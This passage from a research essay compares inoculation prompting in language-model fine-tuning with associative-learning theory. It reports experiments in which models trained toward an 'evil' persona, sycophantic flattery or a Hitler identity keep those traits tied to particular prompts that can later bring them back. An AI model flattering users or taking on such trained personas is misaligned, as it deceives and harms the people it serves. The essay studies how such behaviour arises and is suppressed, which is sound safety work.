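| Nothing | 3.70 | 92 |
| Prompts that ask for the trait | 3.36 | 32 |
| Neutral prompts | 3.83 | about 87 |
| Steering pattern for the trait | 3.97 | 33 |
| Random pattern of the same size | 3.94 | about 90 |

The prompt results agree with the blocking account. Prompts that lowered the loss also protected the model, and neutral prompts did neither. Grant and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts that elicited a trait more strongly gave better protection, just as a better-trained cue should block more. But steering protected the model equally well while raising the loss, so this kind of defence doesn't always require a smaller error.

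Grant and colleagues also examined the gradient. In ordinary fine-tuning, it pushed the model's internal activity further in the direction associated with "evil". The prompts reduced that push almost to zero, as one would expect from blocking. However, removing this part of the gradient by hand barely changed the outcome of ordinary training (a rating of 89.6 against 90.0), and the prompts protected the model just as well without it. If the prompts work by reducing an error, most of the relevant error must lie in other directions.

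### Blocking or dependence on the prompt

The Rescorla-Wagner rule also predicts that training with a prompt can weaken a trait the model already has. If the prompt and the rest of the input each predict the trait fully, together they predict twice as much as occurs, so the error is negative and both should lose strength. Psychologists call this overexpectation, and Vafidis and Rangel's model reproduces it. Yet when Grant and colleagues further trained a model that had already learned to be "evil", training with the prompts lowered its rating by only 0.7 points more than training without them. Steering lowered it by 61 points. Single fixed prompts removed a little more of the trait in a model with milder training.

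Inoculation prompts therefore prevent learning much better than they reverse it. This fits a learner trained with cross-entropy better than it fits the Rescorla-Wagner rule, because such a learner's error never turns negative for an outcome that always occurs. The comparison is loose because a language model predicts many possible words at once and can overestimate some of them.

A competing explanation is that the model learns the trait just as thoroughly but ties it to the prompt. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) reports that even a fixed, arbitrary prompt can stop a trait from appearing when the prompt is absent, and that rephrasing the prompt during training reduces this effect.

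Several of Grant and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. For sycophancy, the tendency to flatter the user, one fixed prompt reduced the rating from 94.1 to 5.6 on average, while drawing at random from three prompts reduced it only to 41.1. If only how well each prompt predicted the trait mattered, using several should have worked about as well as using one. Changing the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, between training and testing also removed most of the "evil" that remained after inoculation.

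The prompts also affected harmless habits. When every "evil" training answer was also in capitals, the three prompts reduced the later use of capitals from 99.4% to 54.8%. Blocking can't easily explain that, because a request for evil doesn't predict capitals. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, each outcome has its own prediction error, so a cue blocks learning only about outcomes it already predicts.

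Two effects from the animal experiments could explain the loss. The prompt may have overshadowed the rest of the input, which would have become a stronger predictor of capitals if the prompt had been absent from training. Or the model may have used capitals less because the test lacked something that was always present in training, an effect called generalization decrement. A useful control would be to train a model without any prompt and test it with a new, irrelevant one. If adding the prompt made the model use capitals much less often, unfamiliarity would be enough to explain at least part of the loss.

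Whichever explanation is right, inoculated models often keep what they learned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models whose training data led them to identify themselves as Hitler. One inoculation prompt was an instruction to answer as a well-known 20th-century person might have. The trained models never claimed to be Hitler without the prompt, but did so 90% of the time with it. Such a vague prompt seems unlikely to have produced this answer so often before training, so the models probably learned to associate it with Hitler. If so, the prompt gained associative strength during training, as a cue does in overshadowing, whereas a blocking cue has its strength beforehand.

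In the same study, 6% of answers were misaligned with a different inoculation prompt, compared with 11% without inoculation. Some apparently harmless system prompts raised the rate significantly. Tan and colleagues had also found that various prompts could still bring out the trait, and the conference version of *Inoculation Prompting* replaced "suppress" in its title with "reduce". According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that revive an inoculated behaviour most strongly put the model in an internal state close to its state during inoculation. Animals likewise respond more strongly to a new stimulus the more it resembles the one they were trained on.
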